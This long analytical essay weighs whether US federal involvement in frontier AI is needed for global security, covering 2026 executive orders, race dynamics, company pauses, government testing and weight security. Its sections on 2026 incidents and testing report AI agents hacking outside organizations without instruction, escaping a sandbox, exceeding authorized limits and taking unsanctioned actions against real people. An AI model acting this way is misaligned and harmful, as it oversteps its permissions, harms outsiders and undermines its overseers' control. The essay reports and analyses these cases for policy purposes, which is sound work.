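# Is the United States government's role in frontier AI development necessary for global security?

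## What does the question ask, and what does Washington do now?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarize a contract and help plan a chemistry experiment, where older systems did one job each. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next. Building a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and expertise that fairly few people have, so few organizations can do it. Most of those that can are American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their main challengers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. None of the leading models came out of a government laboratory, whereas nuclear weapons, the usual comparison, were a state enterprise from the start.

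Some people who worry about AI-assisted war, engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control conclude that the US government has to step in. But a government role in AI can mean anything from buying chatbot subscriptions for its staff to seizing the data centres.

### Five degrees of involvement

- As customer and funder, the government pays for AI and sets terms for what it buys. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each, to OpenAI in June and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Also in July 2025, President Donald Trump barred federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A company that dislikes such terms can turn down the sale.
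- As tester, it examines models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, ideally before release. This is the work of CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. A tester finds things out; what happens next is up to the company.
- As gatekeeper, it can refuse. Since October 2022 the makers of the most advanced AI chips have needed a Commerce Department licence to sell them to China. That is an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. A gate on the models themselves would look more like drug regulation, where a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.
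- As part-owner or partner, it shares in the business. In August 2025 the government took roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so a stake need not bring much control.
- As owner and developer, it does the work itself. The Manhattan Project is the standard example: the US Army owned the sites and the bomb, and firms such as DuPont ran plants under contract. In AI the nearest thing is an Energy Department platform for scientific research, the subject of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025).

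A government can hold several of these roles at once. Washington is already a customer, a tester and (for chips) a gatekeeper, and in 2026 it even issued orders against a single developer, Anthropic. A customer as large as the Pentagon can put more pressure on a supplier than a tester without powers can, so the list does not strictly rank the roles by force. When the lesser roles add up to growing state control over companies that remain privately owned, writers on the subject call it soft nationalization.

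Two thresholds matter most for the argument. The government crosses the first when it goes beyond buying and testing models and becomes a gatekeeper, because the final decision about a model then passes from the company to the government. A gatekeeper can still only stop or delay what companies propose. The government crosses the second threshold when it decides what gets built, which requires it to own the companies or direct them as if it did.

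### Whose security, and what "necessary" demands

Global security is the safety of people in all countries from war, catastrophe and domination, while US national security is the safety of one state. They overlap a great deal, since a man-made pandemic would cross borders, but improving one does not always improve the other.

For example, before the current AI boom, the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows because it let the agency into the computers of foreign targets. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code. Within a month the WannaCry worm had used that code to lock computers in about 150 countries, including some in English hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many owners had not installed it. Keeping the flaw secret helped American espionage, but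 telling Microsoft earlier would have benefited nearly everyone outside the United States and many Americans too.

Frontier models that are good at finding such flaws make this choice more frequent and more consequential. Whoever controls the model can use it to repair the world's software or to stockpile flaws for its own spies. So evidence that a federal role makes the United States safer does not settle whether it makes the world safer, and some of that evidence may suggest that it makes the world less safe.

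A federal role is necessary for a given level of security only if nobody could reach that level without it, so one working substitute would show that the role is unnecessary. For example, if insurers, courts and private auditors could keep models as safe as a federal licensing office could, the office would not be necessary, even if it were cheaper, faster or more legitimate.

Listing good things that the government could do does not show that its role is necessary, and neither does a forecast that it will take over anyway. A poor federal record is weak evidence against necessity by itself, because a role can be necessary even if it is badly performed or not enough on its own. A substitute for the government's role counts against necessity only if it could work in practice. For a world treaty on AI, states would have to be able to agree on it and enforce it before the danger it addresses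 arrives.

The answer also depends a good deal on how much security one wants. For example, anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model. A company's own guards may be enough to stop ordinary criminals from stealing the weights, but there are far fewer substitutes for a state when the thief is the best foreign intelligence service. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about whether the government's role is necessary, because they want different levels of security.

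Arguments for a federal role tend to run three claims together:

1. Some government must be involved in frontier AI.
2. It must be the American government.
3. The American government must lead the work or own it.

Anyone who holds that Washington must lead or own frontier AI must also accept the other two claims, that some government must be involved and that it must be Washington. But someone can think that companies need public oversight and that the European Union, a group of allies or an international agency could provide it. Someone can also think that only Washington will do, but that it needs only to test and license. The common mistake is to show that companies cannot police themselves and then recommend a national project, meaning a single frontier effort under government direction. Showing this supports the claim that some government must be involved, but it takes separate arguments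 to establish that the government must be Washington and that Washington must lead or own the work.

### The federal position in December 2026

The United States began to build a mandatory federal regime, then abandoned it. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to release their models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House still lists the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements, and Trump opened the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

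The US AI Safety Institute survived from the Biden arrangement and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. It is still a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department, several layers below the president. The centre holds the government's main technical knowledge of frontier models, but it began without regulatory powers and sees unreleased models through agreements with their developers.

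The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times, which reproduces the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, attributes the change to the technology's falling popularity and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

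For now, the new term "SI" has the same legal meaning as the old statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, including a spam filter. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, so readers can easily mistake an official document about "SI" for one about that kind of AI.

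Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that the order binds no private party and carries no penalty, but that one provision could matter later. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a new statutory definition. Only Congress can enact the new definition, which could change what falls under every law that relies on the present one.

The Super Intelligence Force is the more substantial novelty. Trump announced it on 4 October on Truth Social, his social network. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces the Force to the September order, but that order's purpose and implementation sections concern terminology and contain nothing about a task force. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* names four leaders:

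- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). None of these six comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and issues the chip licences.

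Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later served as a federal prosecutor in New York. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the Force will not be a research laboratory, so it does not move the government toward building its own models. It will coordinate and advise. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play. It will also review how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. The reference to existing authorities suggests that nobody initially planned to ask for new powers. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* reports that Clayton's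 brief includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" and welcomes this as a start, since Washington had barely engaged with overseeing the industry.

The administration has, in effect, referred the question of Washington's proper role to a committee. Its answer is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. There was no sign of a published report by early December 2026, and the Force's budget and legal powers remain undisclosed. Most recently, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports talks between officials and AI companies over the White House Accord, a set of voluntary company pledges from September.

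Trump has said the mandate is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". These aims concern national security and national advantage. They may also serve people in other countries, but that is a separate claim, which the Force has no stated duty to test.

The Justice Department has its own body, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it by a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. According to passages of the memorandum in the National Law Review, the task force is to organize criminal and civil enforcement, sort out overlapping investigations, recommend priorities and deal with Clayton's Force. It targets foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters that misuse AI. The FBI, the National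 Security Division and the Antitrust Division have seats on it.

It also absorbed the department's earlier AI task force, created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The body that coordinates prosecutions for the misuse of AI is therefore now responsible for those challenges too. It is also to advise on bills that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

It is unclear how much difference the task force will make. When it asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. The lawyers in the National Law Review expect this to slow investigations. Under the memorandum, according to ExecutiveGov, notification should not slow them, and prosecutors can skip it in an emergency. Either way, the task force's job is law enforcement. It can pursue theft and fraud, and one of its leaders wants to press companies to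 maintain internal safeguards, but it does not decide which models a company may train or release.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, and the new members take office in January 2027. *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (St. George, 2026) reported at least 228 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 Senate seats for the Democrats on an early count. Trump has promised vetoes, according to the Associated Press (AP) report *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, published by WSVN. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and the Democrats are far short of both. They can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and bargain over budgets, and the AP names Musk among the possible targets of investigation. The president can keep issuing orders, but a successor can revoke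 them as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. A licensing statute, a new legal definition of AI or money for a public laboratory would need the Democrats and Trump to agree, at least until the next president takes office in January 2029.

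## Can AI companies keep frontier AI safe on their own?

The United States government leaves most decisions about training and releasing frontier models to the companies that build them. Those companies have reasons to be careful, since a serious accident would bring lawsuits and drive away customers and staff. The standard economic argument for government involvement is that these reasons are too weak, because a disaster would mostly hurt people who have no connection with the company. Economists call harm to such outsiders a negative externality.

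Suppose, for illustration, that testing a model costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by two percentage points. The test is then worth $2 billion to society (2% of $100 billion). But if the company would bear only $10 billion of the loss and others would bear the rest, the test is worth only $200 million to the company. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore skip the test, even if its managers know exactly how dangerous the model is.

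Ordinary legal tools would correct this. If courts made the company pay for the whole disaster, the test would be worth $2 billion to the company too. Making it pay for half would be just enough, because 2% of $50 billion is $1 billion, the price of the test. A law could also require the test directly. Neither approach requires state ownership, which would not automatically solve the problem anyway, because the officials running a government laboratory would not personally pay for a disaster either.

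### How a race wears down safety

Competition adds a separate problem. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Their model has these ingredients:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking.
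- Safety (s) is the level of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions have no effect on the risk.

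Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, so the extra risk of disaster costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

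s = µ / (e × n)

and if that comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
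| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer here, and more teams make it more dangerous. The exception is that extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

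In the paper's model, development is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', a result that surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is behind will take risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay in front. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e (about 2.72), up to a maximum of 1. A company can therefore take every precaution if it is far ahead, but almost none if it is barely ahead.

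In this model, every team loses everything if a disaster happens, so none of them shifts the harm onto outsiders. They cut safety anyway, so the race would be a problem even without externalities. Liability could still help. If the winner had to pay for a disaster, causing one would be much worse for it than losing the race, which would work roughly like reducing the enmity between teams.

How well these results apply to real companies depends mainly on three assumptions: there is a single race with a single prize, every precaution slows a team down, and teams cannot make binding agreements. Real AI companies release new models every few months and share a market, so a company that falls behind can catch up within months. Some safety work also makes a product easier to sell. The single-prize assumption would become more realistic if AI systems took over building their successors, because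 a small lead could then grow quickly. The model is too optimistic in one respect, because a company that is losing the race can also cause a disaster. Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages are useful for seeing whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but not for forecasting it.

### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI worked out that its agents had done it. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured evaluations. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also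 probed US government sites.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the Hugging Face case as a warning for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's guess, and the incidents do not establish it. They do show that a company can endanger outsiders before it has released anything, since two of the richest AI companies failed to contain their own systems during tests and outsiders suffered the intrusions.

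AI companies' record on safety promises is also poor. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. It used to include an unconditional pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model behaves much as Anthropic would under this policy when everyone's capabilities are public. The policy may well be sensible for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful, but it means the company no longer promises to pause when the race is closest.

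Yet companies did hold back voluntarily in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It also reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

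Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. CEO Dario Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that period could grow over time, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports.

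These pauses are evidence against the bleakest reading of the race model, in which competition prevents any company from showing restraint, but they are weaker evidence that companies can be relied on. OpenAI paused after things had gone wrong. Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume, and both are at the front of the field, where the model predicts that caution puts a company at the least disadvantage. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

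Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successor, while Anthropic itself waits 14 days. Although the two rules may not cover exactly the same models, the difference gives some idea of how much caution he thinks is right but will not adopt alone.

### Why companies that can pause still ask for help

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies called on governments to pace frontier development, which means slowing it enough for safety work to keep up. Their bosses later made the same request. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept the letter's claim that companies are moving rapidly toward fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They favour preparing for pacing, though they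 are not certain it would do more good than harm, partly because a government might regulate badly.

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. These are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but an agreement on pace is harder, and Amodei says some forms of it will need government support.

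One reason is antitrust law. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict their output, and a pact among AI companies to train more slowly could look a lot like such an agreement, even if the companies had good motives. Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff in September, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that rivals may be hard to persuade. The government could remove the legal obstacle by saying which kinds of cooperation on safety it will allow. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends such guidance. Providing it would be a very small role for the government, far smaller than running a licensing office.

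Even with legal permission to make a safety agreement, a company would still need a way to know whether its rivals were keeping it. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It proposed that laboratories agree on a series of capability thresholds and that none cross a threshold without showing that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan also does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

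The race model suggests that one part of this plan, OpenAI's promise to publish its perplexity scores, could make companies take more risks. In the model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities than when nobody knows anything. Companies can already judge their rivals fairly well from released products, so complete ignorance is no longer possible. But publishing scores without any way to check safeguards would tell companies more about their rivals' capabilities without giving them the safety information that might reassure them.

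The companies' appeals to government may also be self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for AI development to slow down. A leading company has obvious reasons to favor a rule that slows everyone, and warnings about dangerous AI can also advertise how powerful its products are. But Amodei could still be right, since the obstacles to a voluntary agreement exist whatever his motives. Distrust of the companies' motives is also a poor reason to leave the decisions to them. Fortune quotes Amodei himself as saying that he is "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies".

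So far the federal government has offered little help with pacing AI development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The companies therefore showed restraint in 2026 with little encouragement from the White House, which is a point in favour of private governance.

### The case for private governance

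The best case for leaving safety to private parties relies on several pressures on companies, not on the good character of chief executives. Courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. Companies buy insurance against these claims, and insurers charge careless companies more. Insurers rely on independent auditors to find out which companies are careless. Customers and job candidates avoid companies with bad reports. Such a system could adapt faster than a federal agency, and no president could turn it against a company he disliked.

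Similar self-regulation has worked in the nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's reactors, because they knew that another accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry. The institute grades each plant, and the grades affect what the owner pays for insurance.

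AI companies already feel some of these pressures. Amodei calls the effect of reputation a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always took more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party describing his own success, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Customers matter too. CNAS expects businesses and government agencies to be more cautious buyers than consumers, which gives companies that sell mainly to them a commercial reason to be safe.

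These pressures are weakest where the possible harm is greatest. Liability, for example, can't make a company lose more than it owns. If the company in the earlier example owns only $10 billion, it will go bankrupt after losing that amount, even if a court orders it to pay $100 billion. The test is again worth $0.2 billion to the company, so the company skips it. Victims would also have to show which model caused the harm, which could be very hard after an engineered pandemic, and in the worst cases there might be no working court to hear them. Amodei himself wants regulation in addition to liability and thinks neither is enough alone.

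Compulsory insurance would help cover damages that a bankrupt company couldn't pay, but only if insurers were willing to sell it. Insurers base prices on past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe they could learn from. A single flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a reactor might cause. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited operators' liability and promised public money for claims above the private coverage. The act allowed the industry to grow but left the public bearing part of the risk, which is the problem the externality argument describes.

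Auditors need access, and the company decides how much they get. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access an employee has. He also asks who would decide whether a company's risk report is good enough, and suspects that a company could game the report if it wanted to. An auditor who can only publish criticism, and whom the company can replace, has limited influence if the company is determined to go ahead.

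Reputation has a similar weakness, since people can only punish what they can see. Customers can't see how a company uses an unreleased model internally, and CNAS warns that governments may also find this use hard to monitor. Companies aren't required to disclose most of the information that Fist and colleagues want about automated AI research, so they release only some of it or none. In the Hugging Face case, the public learned of the problem because the agents attacked a target outside OpenAI. It might never have heard about a similar failure that stayed inside OpenAI's own computers.

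Even the nuclear industry's self-regulation depended on the federal government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a reactor whose managers ignored the industry's own inspectors. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The industry's institute had already criticized the plant but could not order a shutdown.

AI has no equivalent of that final power, and a voluntary scheme covers only the companies that join it. If four companies wait 90 days before they use a new model to build the next one, a fifth that doesn't wait gains 90 days on them. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants binding rules because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. The other four can refuse to hire the fifth company's staff or buy its products, but only a public authority can lawfully make it stop. That authority need not be federal,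 since California already has a law on frontier AI safety, and it need not own any of the companies.

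## What can only a government do?

Supporters of a federal role want the government to do six things besides stopping reckless companies: test models against secret knowledge, guard model weights from spies, force companies to disclose what they are building, let rivals coordinate on safety, make treaties and handle emergencies. A state has some advantage in all six, but private evaluators or the British government may be able to do some of them well enough.

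### Testing against secret knowledge

To test whether a model reveals dangerous knowledge, a tester has to recognize a dangerous answer. This is hardest with nuclear weapons. American law treats most information about their design as secret from the moment someone works it out, so a company can't simply hire a physicist to grade its model's answers. Anthropic went instead to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that maintains the country's warheads. The agency's experts tested Anthropic's Claude models and helped build a filter for nuclear questions. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the filter had distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

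Spy agencies have a similar advantage in hacking because they know about unpublished software flaws and methods of attack. The White House's June order tries to use this knowledge by having agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order creates no licensing requirement, and the test covers only hacking, not biological or nuclear weapons.

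It is hard to tell how well this works. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director wants "access to all the models" but would not confirm that any developer had let the agency see an unreleased one. The White House has also excluded models with publicly available weights, which anyone can download and alter.

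Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. So civil servants do not have to do all the classified testing themselves, although a government must still share its secrets with the testers.

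### What the testers found in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the strongest public record of any government tester. It published about 40 blog posts in the first ten months of 2026, many on the abilities of named frontier models. In the spring it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

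By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had also solved AISI's hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The test took five months to prepare, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards and calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". But the network had no human defenders, which made it easier to break into than a well-guarded real network.

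Private evaluators found much the same without any state powers. Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any challenge in the top category. METR, a nonprofit, has measured AI progress since 2025 by how long the tasks AI can complete would take a skilled person, and AISI now uses a similar measure for hacking.

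Private and government evaluators both depend on the developer for access to a model. OpenAI let METR, a private evaluator, test GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off, according to a LessWrong discussion, *Model access for third parties*. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, could not test Anthropic's Fable without the filters that restrict help with AI research. AISI, a government body, has more money than most private evaluators and closer ties to intelligence agencies, but it cannot demand a model either.

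AISI now relies on Washington's consent as well. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, although it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. American officials reasonably want to secure their own systems first, but the request weakens the best existing substitute for American testing. If AISI falls behind as a result, that will be poor evidence that only the United States can do this testing.

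Government testers can cause accidents too. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It later examined why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a software supply chain attack.

Most testing does not require a government. The classified part does, but any government with the relevant secrets and access to the models could do it. Britain, for example, has nuclear weapons and a first-rate signals-intelligence agency.

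### Protecting model weights from spies

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, published the standard study of weight theft. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal a model and defined five security levels. Each level should usually stop a particular class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
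|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

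Nevo and colleagues thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that getting there would take years of research and probably help from national-security agencies. Money alone would not be enough, because a company does not know the secret methods that the best attackers use and so cannot test its defences against them. It also cannot check job applicants against intelligence files, and it has no lawful way to hack back at a foreign spy agency or threaten the agency's government with sanctions.

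Companies have made progress on the lower levels of RAND's security scale. In 2025 Google tied its security recommendations to that scale, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. At a limit of one megabyte a second, for example, copying one terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic said at the time that these protections were not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

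The US government has taken up the security of frontier models, but little is public about what it has built. A presidential memo of June 2026 directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A year earlier, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed how the government could promote strong security for model weights as an open research question. Government help doesn't guarantee security either, since the WannaCry worm used attack code that the NSA had developed.

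Guarding the weights may also keep a model's abilities from others for less time than supporters hope. The AI Security Institute found in July that the best models with public weights were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps so quickly. If they do, a thief who fails to steal a model may need to wait only a few months for a free one of similar ability.

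To defend against the best spies, a company probably needs help from the government of the country where its model weights and staff are. For most frontier models, that country is the United States, but a company that keeps copies of its weights in foreign data centres also needs help from the governments there.

### Making companies disclose what they know

A private evaluator can ask a company for information, and an insurer or a large customer can demand it in a contract, but none of them can fine a company that refuses to deal with them. A legislature can require reports from every developer and punish false reporting. This matters most for models that a company uses internally and never sells.

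Fist and colleagues describe two bills introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover, among other things, an internal model that proved able to speed up AI research substantially.

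The president could collect information from frontier AI companies without a new law. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026), the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein recommend surveying these companies quarterly under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president gather information about the country's industrial base. The survey could cover internal models, and the government could keep the answers confidential. Biden's reporting rule, which Trump revoked, relied on the same act.

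Compelling disclosure therefore requires a public authority, but not necessarily the federal government. The European Union can demand information from any company that wants to sell a powerful model there. It would have more trouble getting information about a model kept inside its developer's American offices, but California could require reports on such a model. The Justice Department's task force has the job of challenging state AI laws in court, so here too federal policy could remove a substitute for federal action.

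### Letting rivals agree on safety

American companies already compare testing methods and develop best practices through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading laboratories support. Frazier and Rozenshtein think antitrust problems could arise if the forum helped companies jointly decide whether and how to release models with particular abilities. Sharing release schedules and capability forecasts could also reduce competition, even if the companies did so for safety.

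Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a way around the problem. It works in four steps:

1. The president consults the companies about a voluntary agreement that would serve the national defence, which by law includes protecting critical infrastructure.
2. The attorney general consults the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.
3. The attorney general decides whether the companies could reasonably achieve the same purpose in a way that restricts competition less. If they could, the agreement cannot go ahead.
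4. A company that joins can raise the agreement as a defence if someone sues or prosecutes it under antitrust law.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to let competing firms coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A similar agreement on AI could set conditions under which no member would release a model. It would give members a defense under antitrust law, but joining would be voluntary, so it would not stop a company that refused to wait.

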